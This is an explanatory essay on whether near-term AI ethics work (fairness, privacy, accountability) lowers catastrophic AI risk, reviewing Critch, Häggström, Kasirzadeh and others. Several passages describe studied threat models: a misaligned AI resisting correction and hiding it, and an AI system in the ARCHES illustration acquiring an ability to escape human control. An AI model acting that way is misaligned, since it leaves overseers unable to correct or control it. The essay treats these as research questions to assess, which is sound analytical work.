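# Does near-term AI ethics work reduce long-term catastrophic risk from advanced AI?

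## What near-term AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk are

Near-term AI ethics is research and practice on harms from AI systems already in use, mainly unfairness, loss of privacy, opacity and lack of accountability. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, up to human extinction. The two areas involve mostly different people, who have different ideas of what has gone wrong when an AI system causes harm. But many of the same companies build the systems that concern both groups, and the same legislatures regulate them, so work on today's harms might also provide some protection against catastrophe, though researchers disagree about whether it does.

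### Harms from systems already in use

Fairness work aims to find and remove patterns in a system's behaviour that favour or disfavour particular groups. A typical case is a bank's lending model that rejects applicants from one group more often than those from another. Whether the gap is unfair depends on how fairness is defined, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, note that there are many definitions. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 80 in the first would repay a loan but only 50 in the second. A model that approves exactly those who would repay treats all creditworthy applicants alike, but it approves 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. And if the second group repays less often because of past discrimination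 in jobs and housing, even a perfectly accurate model perpetuates the effects of that discrimination.

Privacy work concerns people's loss of control over personal information when developers train AI systems on it. For example, someone who described an illness on a public forum ten years ago never agreed to let developers train a chatbot on the post. That person has no practical way to remove the information from the trained model, and the chatbot may repeat it to strangers.

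Transparency means openness about either a system or a company. A bank is transparent about its system when it tells a rejected applicant which entries on her form counted against her. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires company transparency (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that releases a new model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could comply in full without anyone understanding how the model's internal workings produce its outputs, which is the subject of interpretability research.

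Accountability means that someone must answer for what an AI system does. Without it, a bank that rejects an applicant may blame its software vendor, and the vendor may blame the data. A rule that makes the bank liable for a discriminatory refusal, whoever wrote the model, settles who is responsible and gives the bank a reason to test the model before buying it.

The field covers more than these four topics. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), also includes deepfakes, intellectual property and AI's carbon footprint. *Near-term AI ethics*, a reference entry on the discussion site EA Forum, includes autonomous weapons, which also appear on lists of catastrophic risks.

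### What counts as a catastrophe

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use "catastrophic" for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. They reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It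 also excludes a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, however severe, because that would not be a single incident.

### How AI might cause one

The most familiar route is misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skill and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a drug-discovery system built to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say it is hard to judge how much material obstacles still hold attackers back. In 2025, several developers released models with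 extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Second, an AI system could cause harm that nobody intends by pursuing a goal that nobody wanted. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a given person or institution wants, and it can fail in ordinary ways. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

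Häggström gives the further argument needed to get from there to catastrophe. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, and is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and to hide that it was doing so. Häggström concedes that this is not a theorem. According to Bengio and colleagues, the danger requires that a system be able to undermine human control, that it tend to use that ability, and that people deploy it somewhere with the access to do damage. Experts disagree about how likely it is that all three will occur together, and some think they never will. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at that time lacked the necessary capabilities. They also reported that the length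 of task an AI agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so the judgment needs regular revision.

Catastrophe might also arrive without any system rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and governments depend on taxpayers who work. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people in this way, and people will be less able to steer them. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Companies that had replaced their workers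 could spend some of the gains on lobbying for rules that favour more replacement. Each step might look like economic growth, but Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to secure even their basic needs. They also think that aligning each individual system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to stop it. A critic of such scenarios points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

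The remaining risks are conflict and concentrated power. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that armies will hand decisions to machines to keep pace with rivals, and that an accident will then escalate too quickly for any officer to intervene. They also fear that a government could use AI for surveillance and censorship so thorough that it could never be removed from power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a related danger, that a small group could dominate the world if it owned advanced AI that gave it a decisive advantage over everyone else. The AI in this scenario is perfectly aligned, in the sense that it does what its owners want.

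No single safeguard covers all of these routes to catastrophe. Better alignment would help against AI systems with unwanted goals but would do little to stop a dictator who controls an obedient system. Work on present harms may likewise help with some routes but not others.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers often call the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these words run together four separate matters:

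- capabilities, meaning whether the harm comes from current systems or from far more advanced ones
- the time of the impacts, which may be immediate or distant
- certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem
- extremity, or how large the harm could be.

All four are matters of degree. Authors switch between them, sometimes within a single definition. For instance, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

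The lending model shows what the labels hide. The table places two of its possible harms on the four dimensions.

| Dimension | One applicant loses a loan to a biased model | Many such models entrench inequality for generations |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | Current systems |
| Time of impacts | Immediate | Decades |
| Certainty | Fairly high: an auditor can compare refusals | Low: it depends on how institutions respond |
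| Extremity | Serious for the applicant, small for society | Possibly society-wide |

The lost loan is "near-term" on every row. Entrenched inequality, which comes from the same technology, is "long-term" on every row except the first. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise two questions that researchers may neglect because they belong to neither camp: whether inequality will become entrenched, and whether systems that need large amounts of data will change what people expect to keep private. They do not claim to know that either will happen.

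Catastrophic AI risk may also be near-term. Häggström recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median arrival of transformative AI 30 years away, but by 2024 many estimates had dropped below ten years. "Long-term" is an odd label for something leading experts expect within the decade. Bristow and colleagues add that "near-term" is also inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that the term slightly belittles the people who work on them. They also object to the labels "ethics" and "safety", because concern for future generations is an ethical position and a wrongful arrest threatens the safety of the person arrested.

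Loose use of these labels has already confused at least one debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem already. They see a conflict of motives behind many such disagreements, since the most severe possible harms tend to be the ones people understand least. The name "near-term AI ethics" still works if "near-term" means only that the systems exist now, without implying how long or how severe their effects will be.

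### Where the two fields came from

AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Its two main conferences, on AI, Ethics, and Society and on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, date from 2018. The fear of losing control of machines is older, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced it in the early decades of computing. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it into an argument that AI could cause human extinction, and in 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned it into a technical agenda, including how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, gave AI safety much of its momentum. According to *Bridging the Gap in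 the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), AI safety still has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it.

AI safety also grew out of ordinary engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed 383 papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are everyday reliability problems. The search favoured peer-reviewed work and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, so the sample leans towards engineering. Safety and ethics researchers still differ in outlook. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a safety researcher faced with a harmful system tends to suspect a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher asks whose interests the objective served. They also found that over 80% of collaborations stay within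 one field or the other. Official assessments have begun to divide in the same way. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those subjects to other bodies.

### The question

Near-term AI ethics work reduces catastrophic risk if catastrophe is less likely in a world where people do this work than in an otherwise identical world where they do not. The work could be worthwhile without meeting this test. It could reduce the risk a lot, barely change it, or even increase it by drawing effort away from something more protective. The size of the effect also depends on which routes to catastrophe the work affects and how much of the risk each one carries. If, for illustration, misuse accounted for a fifth of the total risk, and accountability rules written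 for today's systems halved that part without changing the rest, the total would fall by about a tenth.

Timing also matters, because a reform can prevent a catastrophe only if it takes effect beforehand. The AI researcher Andrew Critch forecast in 2020 that companies would find much of this work profitable by about 2030. The question is therefore whether work on present harms lowers the probability of catastrophe, by how much, and whether it does so soon enough.

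## The forecast that commercial incentives will make AI ethics work pay

The convergence view is that near-term AI ethics, driven by commercial incentives, will address much of societal-scale safety within about a decade. Societal-scale safety means preventing harms to society as a whole, whether or not they are as bad as extinction. Critch, then a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued for a version of this view in a September 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He gave more of his reasoning two months later in a long post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020).

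His main concern was existential safety, by which he meant preventing AI from causing human extinction or anything of comparable moral weight. He sorted the necessary work by whether companies would have reason to do it. They already had reason to make AI systems reliable and to make them do what a customer wants. He expected transparency, fairness and accountability to become profitable too in "the next 10 years or something". Companies had previously only been afraid of getting them wrong. But he thought markets would never solve multi-stakeholder problems, which arise when many people or institutions use many AI systems that affect one another, and he considered these the problems most likely to kill us.

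### What companies already have reason to solve

A robust system keeps working when conditions change. Critch's example is a car that learned to drive on dry roads and then has to drive in rain. It should either adapt or notice that something is wrong and pull over. He saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about robustness.

He said the same of alignment in its simplest form, where one AI system serves one person or institution. Netflix had run a public contest to improve its film recommendations, which Critch called an alignment problem because the system had to learn what viewers wanted. The more powerful an AI system is, the more its maker needs to solve this problem, since nobody will buy a system they cannot direct.

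Critch thought that progress on single-user alignment shortened the time available for the problems that worried him most. Once companies can make a powerful system obey its user, he reasoned, they can sell it, and copies will spread through the economy. Society then has little time left to prepare for how those copies will interact. He still encouraged people to study single-user alignment if it interested them, because they might learn to think better about the larger problem.

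### What he expected to become profitable

Critch used "transparency" to mean the ability of engineers to see what their own system is doing, which is close to interpretability and quite different from a company's openness towards the public. In 2020 he judged it "not yet profitable" because no large technology company was beating its rivals by having better tools for looking inside its models, and none was advertising for transparency engineers. He expected this to change when poor understanding of a system became the main obstacle to the next product. He said that anyone who specialised in transparency in 2020 would be in high demand ten years later.

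He gave no comparable reason in the interview for expecting fairness and accountability to be profitable, though there could be one. A bank whose model wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants loses the interest they would have paid, so it would gain from correcting that error. It might also pay more for a model whose vendor accepted liability for mistakes. But it would have no such reason to equalise approval rates between groups if that meant making loans it expected to lose money on, so the profit motive favours some definitions of fairness over others.

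Critch argued that ethics work could help prevent a catastrophe because many ways of destroying the world would play out over years and involve many parties, unlike a car crash, which happens in one place at one moment. In that respect they resemble the problems that ethics researchers study more than those that safety engineers study. He described ethics as principles that let many agents work together without spoiling things for one another. Critch and Krueger (2020) made a similar argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report from June of the same year. They wrote that unfair or opaque AI systems rarely threatened anyone's physical safety at the time, but that if AI became far more powerful, the ethics of how people govern it could become a matter of survival, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public now.

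They also warned that safety techniques which work on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a "false sense of security".

Critch also made a cultural argument. For decades, computer scientists had described the benefits of their research and left out the harms, partly because this helped them win grants. By 2020 this was changing, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun to require authors to discuss the negative effects of their work. Critch thought that people worried about racial bias and people worried about extinction had been struggling against the same habit, and that anyone who feared extinction and got angry at others for discussing unfair loans would slow a change both groups needed.

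### What markets never reach

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Critch's example is a driver who gets to work on time but pollutes the air. Her own share of the damage is tiny, and if she gives up her car while everyone else keeps theirs, she falls behind. Countries face the same problem with fossil fuels. Critch thought human extinction would most likely result from externalities. Many AI systems might each do what their owners wanted, while their combined effects made the world unliveable for people.

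Critch and Krueger describe a small-scale version. Group A releases a system that manages machine-learning projects online but lacks one ability it would need to escape human control. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Neither group is solely responsible for the dangerous system, and each may have had its own good reasons to carry on. They offer this as an illustration, not a prediction, but they argue that once one institution can delegate work effectively to a powerful AI system, others will probably have incentives to seek a share in controlling it or to copy it.

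The number of interactions also makes safety harder to guarantee. Suppose people hand tasks to AI systems a million times, and each time carries a small chance of disaster. Critch calculated that to be even 55% sure of avoiding disaster altogether, one would need to be about 99.99994% sure of avoiding it each time.

Critch thought such problems would persist because solving them is nobody's job. In the interview he compared them to an unexpected medical bill. The patient, the doctor, the insurer and the person who booked the appointment could each have checked that the insurance covered the visit. None of them wanted the patient to go without care, and none was clearly at fault. Critch expected public anger to force AI companies to deal with harms that were obviously their responsibility. He expected much less attention to harms for which several companies, industries or countries shared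 responsibility.

A national government can solve some of these problems, for example by making rival fleets of self-driving cars follow the same rules, but no equivalent authority exists for the whole world. Critch also accepted that industry would solve some multi-stakeholder problems when it was profitable, though the solutions would be designed to make money rather than to prevent extinction. He expected the rest to stay neglected "even 10, 20 years from now". He said that if humanity survived the next 60 years with AI, it would be because people who cared about risks on this scale held power in the institutions that govern AI's use.

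Critch and Krueger are less definite about this in the ARCHES report. They note that governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They contrast this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden stock-market fall that they attribute to competing firms' trading algorithms. They decline to predict which precedent AI will follow and recommend preparing for the worse one.

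Critch's version of the convergence view is therefore fairly modest. He said the coming wave of ethics work would solve "a bunch more" of existential safety, then corrected himself to say the work would at least address it. By his account, the largest part of the danger would remain.

### How research makes regulation possible

Critch's November post adds a second mechanism, which does not depend on profit. It starts with governance demand, meaning social or political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid some effect on society. People may demand that AI be fair, or that it not cause human extinction, whether or not they are customers of the companies they pressure. Critch's example was Twitter's decision to maintain a policy on civic integrity, which he saw as a response to pressure from its employees and the society around it.

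The lending model from the previous section can illustrate how he thought research turns such a demand into a rule. Suppose legislators want banks to give every rejected applicant an accurate explanation. The companies that sell lending models reply that this is technically impossible. Legislators cannot easily check this claim and are reluctant to pass a law that nobody can obey. Then researchers publish a method that produces accurate explanations. One vendor adopts it, and the others can no longer plausibly call it impossible. Companies, legislators and the public come to expect explanations to become a legal or professional standard. In Critch's terms, the research has made the demand legitimate, and a law becomes politically possible.

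Companies can more easily call a demand unreasonable, whether or not they believe it, when the method for meeting it is ten years of research away than when it is one year away. Critch therefore urged computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start work early on meeting them. He also told them not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were, because people would then stop trusting claims that a demand could be met.

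He thought this was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety. Research on fairness and interpretability responded to existing demands, and each demand that researchers showed could be met strengthened the case for governing AI at all. This argument holds even if ethics work never becomes profitable, since a law can require companies to do things that cost them money. But it works only where doubt about technical feasibility prevents a law from passing. A better algorithm will not help much if the obstacle is lobbying or lack of interest.

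Critch discussed privacy in terms of law and did not include it among the things he expected to become profitable. In the November post he called the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, a very good step, though far from perfect. He thought it was valuable because it settled whether governments would regulate technology companies' use of data at all, so legislators could now improve the rules without reopening that question. In a later reply to a critic, he suggested that legislators might next restrict what AI systems do with the data they have, for instance by forbidding its use to manipulate people.

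Critch also saw a limit to data protection. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength without any data from human games. A company could develop a dangerous system in the same way, without using anyone's personal information, so he wanted rules on the private use of computing power too.

### How he scored the research areas

In the same post, Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10, which he called "entirely subjective". The helpfulness score is his estimate of the contribution that further research in an area would make to existential safety, allowing for the harm that others might do with the results. The neglect score measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary, regardless of how fashionable the area is. These are his scores for the four areas closest to the forecast.

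| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Critch's scores fit the interview best for interpretability, which he expected to go from fairly neglected to well served within ten years. They fit less well for accountability, which he rated just as helpful but expected to still be about half neglected in 2030, when it was supposed to have become profitable. Fairness already had plenty of researchers in 2020, so a new commercial incentive had less room to make a difference.

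Interpretability scored highly for three reasons. Developers who understand their systems are less likely to misjudge them, and outsiders can hold a developer to account before a system does serious damage. The third reason, which Critch thought might matter most, is that interpretable systems might make it easier for governments and companies to agree on treaties. Those that rely heavily on AI could otherwise become too opaque to one another to cooperate. If he was right, interpretability work that companies do for profit could help with some multi-stakeholder problems that the profit motive alone would never solve.

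Robustness scored only 1, although an unreliable AI system is dangerous. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough to sell. On that assumption, more robustness research would lead to an earlier release without making the released product much safer.

This reasoning is a problem for the rest of his forecast, because it implies that a field can become more profitable while becoming less useful for preventing catastrophe. If poor interpretability delays new products, as Critch expected, then progress in interpretability will also speed up their release. He saw part of this problem, writing that he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability research if all of it came to serve commercial or military goals.

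### From fair products to accountable companies

Critch gave four reasons for thinking that fairness research helps existential safety. It gives researchers practice in turning a value that serves society as a whole, and that most people can accept, into a form a computer can use. It makes them notice the society around their inventions, which he thought was gradually giving them a stronger sense of civic responsibility. It could also discourage unfair uses of power, such as putting all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, and he hoped this would count against releasing very powerful systems too early or in ways that concentrated power in a few hands. Finally, it helps meet an existing governance demand, which makes AI easier to govern.

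Two of these reasons concern researchers' habits. They could hold even if fairness algorithms were useless against a catastrophe, but they are hard to test. The argument about power requires people to extend a principle they apply to loan decisions to the decision to build a dangerous system. That is a large step, and Critch acknowledged that most fairness researchers did not have existential safety in mind.

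Critch's case for accountability is more concrete. He observed that a technology company in 2020 could develop almost any algorithm in its own laboratory, with no public rules on how to handle a misaligned superintelligence or a powerful tool for predicting and controlling human behaviour. He contrasted this with the treatment of pharmaceutical companies. Most companies may not knowingly create synthetic viruses, and a company that wants to must first show that it can handle them safely, then follow standard procedures and submit to outside audits. It could not make up its own safety rules on the grounds that it did not plan to release the virus. Critch thought society should eventually stop accepting this excuse from AI companies too.

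Machine-learning systems are often black boxes, meaning that even their makers cannot see how they reach their results. This had made some researchers uncomfortable enough to start holding conferences on accountability. Critch pointed out that technology companies are black boxes to the rest of society in much the same way. He hoped that researchers who asked who should answer for an opaque product would begin to ask the same question about opaque companies. Regulators and company employees might then draw on the researchers' work when writing rules.

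Critch presented this change of attitude as an optimistic possibility. It is the weakest part of the argument, because a researcher can spend years tracing the errors of a lending model without forming any opinion about secret laboratories. Even if the change never came, he argued, automated accountability methods could still help in an economy where AI systems provide many services to many people. They could help detect when those systems were together using up resources or causing pollution on a dangerous scale. Rules on companies themselves, such as California's SB 53, have also begun to appear since 2020.

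### What he has written since

Several readers disputed the November post, including the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Daniel Filan. In his replies the following year, Critch went further than he had in 2020. He argued that giving everyone an AI system that served them more faithfully would not automatically make society safer and might speed up its destruction. AI systems also had to fit into society, which meant being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial. Otherwise, people would fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured. Critch now thought these qualities were necessary to bring existential risk down to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

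Critch's later estimates of how fast AI would develop give more reason to doubt that ethics work will become profitable soon enough. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he gave a 20% chance that developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025 and an 80% chance that they would build it before the end of 2029. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The 2020 forecast was that ethics work would become profitable by about 2030. If both this forecast and his AGI estimates are right, AGI will probably arrive before that change is complete. Its arrival would not itself be a catastrophe, but Critch said in 2020 that he hoped the change would come "before we destroy ourselves", and that hope now looks less likely to be met.

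Critch has continued to write about the themes behind the forecast. In May 2023 he called for "more unification of concerns" in a post about his priorities, and the following month he published a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. His later posts include *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (June 2024) and *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (February 2026). On his personal website, he says he works on extreme risks because they seem neglected relative to their potential importance, which suggests he does not think other work already covers them. He is evidently still interested in treating AI safety as a social problem, but it is unclear whether he still expects fairness and accountability to become profitable by about 2030.

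### What would have to be true

Critch did not list the assumptions behind his forecast. The five conditions below are reconstructed from the interview, the post and the ARCHES report.

1. **The work pays.** Companies must earn more by making their systems fair, transparent and accountable than by ignoring these qualities or merely appearing to have them.
2. **Methods carry over.** Techniques that researchers develop for present systems must still work on much more capable ones, and must work against catastrophic harms as well as everyday ones.
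3. **Rules extend.** Laws and institutions that people create for present harms must make it easier to regulate catastrophic ones, as Critch hoped data protection law would lead to stronger controls.
4. **The fields reinforce each other.** Attention to present harms must make researchers and the public more willing to consider extinction, without using up the effort that would otherwise go into preventing it.
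5. **All of this comes in time.** The methods and rules must be in use before the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

The view could still be right if some of these conditions fail. If the work does not pay, governments can still require it, provided they can pass and enforce the necessary laws. If methods do not carry over, rules might still help. A licensing system like the one for synthetic viruses could restrict a dangerous project even if no existing fairness or interpretability technique worked on the AI that the project produced. Companies could also adopt a useful method without any law.

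However, nothing can substitute for timing. Even if all five conditions held, most of the multi-stakeholder problems would remain, except where better interpretability or stronger institutions helped rival companies and countries reach agreements.

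## The view that present harms and catastrophic risks share the same causes

Critch expected near-term AI ethics to reduce catastrophic risk because companies would profit from it, or because it would help governments regulate AI. Other researchers think the connection is more direct. In their view, unfair, intrusive and unaccountable AI systems already make a catastrophe more likely, so fixing them lowers the risk whether or not the work is profitable.

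Some proponents of this view argue that present AI systems weaken the institutions that would have to cope with a pandemic, a war or a dangerous AI. Others think a catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms. A third argument is that concentrated power, haste and weak oversight may cause both everyday harms and catastrophes. A reader could accept any one of these arguments without the others, but all three require that ethics work make a noticeable difference to the causes it addresses.

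### How present systems could weaken society's defences

The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it may not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which might lead the countries involved to develop or use far worse weapons. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI systems already in use can be risk factors. Their argument does not assume that anyone will build human-level AI. They claim that AI is changing what people know and how states, companies and citizens deal with one another, and that these changes worsen existing dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

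They trace seven pathways. The last column of this table, which is not theirs, lists the closest kind of near-term ethics work for each.

| Pathway | How it could raise existential risk | Closest ethics work |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race over AI | Developers neglect safety and governments neglect other dangers | Little |
| War between great powers | States develop or use nuclear or biological weapons | Limits on autonomous weapons |
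| Malicious use | Attackers design pathogens or spread disinformation | Accountability of developers |
| Surveillance | A repressive regime becomes permanent | Privacy |
| Corporate lobbying | Governments make worse decisions about serious risks | Company transparency and accountability |
| Distorted information | People cannot agree on how to respond to a crisis | Accountability for recommendation systems |
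| Emissions from training | Climate change gets worse | Research on AI's carbon footprint |

The information pathway has the most steps. Search engines and social media make their money from advertising, so companies tune their recommendation systems to hold users' attention. The systems therefore promote angry and emotional posts, which hold attention well. Users become more polarised, which helps false claims spread, and hostile governments exploit the division. Elected politicians then have less reason to compromise, and laws against serious dangers become harder to pass. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the false claims about vaccines that circulated during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments needed the public's cooperation then, and they would need even more trust from the public during an outbreak of a deadlier disease.

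Surveillance could help make a dictatorship permanent, a danger that Hendrycks and colleagues also describe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that even stable democracies have failed to protect people's rights against present surveillance systems. Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments by 2021.

Companies can also pressure the states that are supposed to regulate them. When Australia proposed making platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

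These pathways are plausible, but some may contribute very little. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model emitted as much carbon dioxide as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Training runs have grown since then, but a figure of that kind is negligible beside global emissions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also make a rough comparison by counting how many of their six sources of risk each factor affects. Tension between states affects five and surveillance affects one, though they call such comparisons speculative at best. If the ranking is even roughly right, it weakens the case that ethics work will prevent catastrophe, because research on privacy or fairness does little about rivalry between the United States and China.

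Even if polarisation caused by AI makes a catastrophe more likely, ethics work might remove only a small part of the effect, and other work might achieve more with the same effort. Nobody knows how large these effects are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out ways AI might help people deal with existential risks, so they do not show that present AI raises the total risk.

### From unfair decisions to unrest

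Fairness barely appears in those seven pathways. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales et al., 2023) proposes one that begins with biased models. If a court uses a biased model in sentencing, members of one group get longer sentences and find it harder to return to ordinary life after prison. More of them reoffend, and developers train the next model on those records, which seem to confirm the bias. Similar loops in hiring, lending and medicine could reinforce one another, since someone in poor health will also find it harder to keep a job.

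Bohdal and colleagues describe this with a toy model in which bias is multiplied by a factor β each time developers retrain on the previous system's results. Bias stays the same if β is 1 and roughly doubles after seven rounds if β is 1.1. There is evidence that models can amplify the biases in their data, but Bohdal and colleagues give no measured value of β for a real system over several generations. The growth also has a limit, because a bank's rejection rate for a group cannot exceed 100%.

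Next, people protest against the systems that disadvantage them. Institutions that have come to rely on the systems, perhaps because they lack staff, are slow to remove them, and some of the protesters turn to violence. Bohdal and colleagues expect unfair AI to be only one of several strains. They compare it with the drought that may have contributed to Syria's 2011 uprising and to the long civil war that followed. They argue that if unfair AI and climate change strained many countries at once, civil wars could endanger civilisation.

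Each of these steps could happen, but the last steps need much more support than the first. Many societies have practised severe discrimination for centuries without AI and without ending civilisation. The French Revolution and the Indian independence movement, which Bohdal and colleagues give as examples of unrest fed by inequality, led to new political orders. And a biased model adds to unrest only if its decisions are more unfair than those of the judges and loan officers it replaces, or if it makes unfair decisions harder to challenge. Bohdal and colleagues themselves think people can avoid the worst outcomes, partly because so many researchers and institutions already work on fairness.

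*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, proposes a shorter causal chain. It suggests that human rights violations could erode democracy, and that weakened democracies could fail to coordinate and would then be unable to deal with existential threats. The paper considers this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, but this comparison is a judgment, because the paper doesn't estimate how likely any of the steps is.

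### A catastrophe built from smaller harms

In the pathways so far, AI mostly makes some other disaster worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the smaller harms could themselves become the catastrophe. She distinguishes two hypotheses:

- **Decisive risk** is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. A familiar example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it.
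- **Accumulative risk** comes from a series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken society, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

She compares AI's effects to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage but together emissions can push the climate past a point of no return. She adds that AI's effects would interact as well as add up. For example, a false story could cause a run on a bank, and the crisis could make people readier to believe the next false story. As such disruptions spread, society would become less able to correct itself.

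In her scenario, set in 2040, AI assistants and household devices are everywhere, and criminals have taken over many of the devices to attack power and communication networks. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

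Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts cause financial markets to crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order at home and cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

If catastrophe can happen this way, much of near-term AI ethics is already work on existential risk. Privacy law, protection against manipulation and rules on who is responsible for a system's errors would each remove part of the strain. A modest improvement could prevent collapse if it kept society just short of the tipping point, but it would not affect the outcome if society was already far past that point or was never going to reach it. Nobody knows where such a point lies, and Kasirzadeh leaves the methods for finding it to future research.

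She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is ambiguous evidence, because it also showed that a connected world can survive a fast-spreading shock. She answers a second objection, that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by saying that the difficulty is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. That is a sensible research programme, but it does not make the scenario more probable.

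Another problem is that the scenario's trigger, simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario supports ethics work only to the extent that a less divided and less unequal world would recover from the same attacks. Such a world might well recover, since trust and functioning governments help in almost any emergency, but it is unclear how much of the damage they would prevent.

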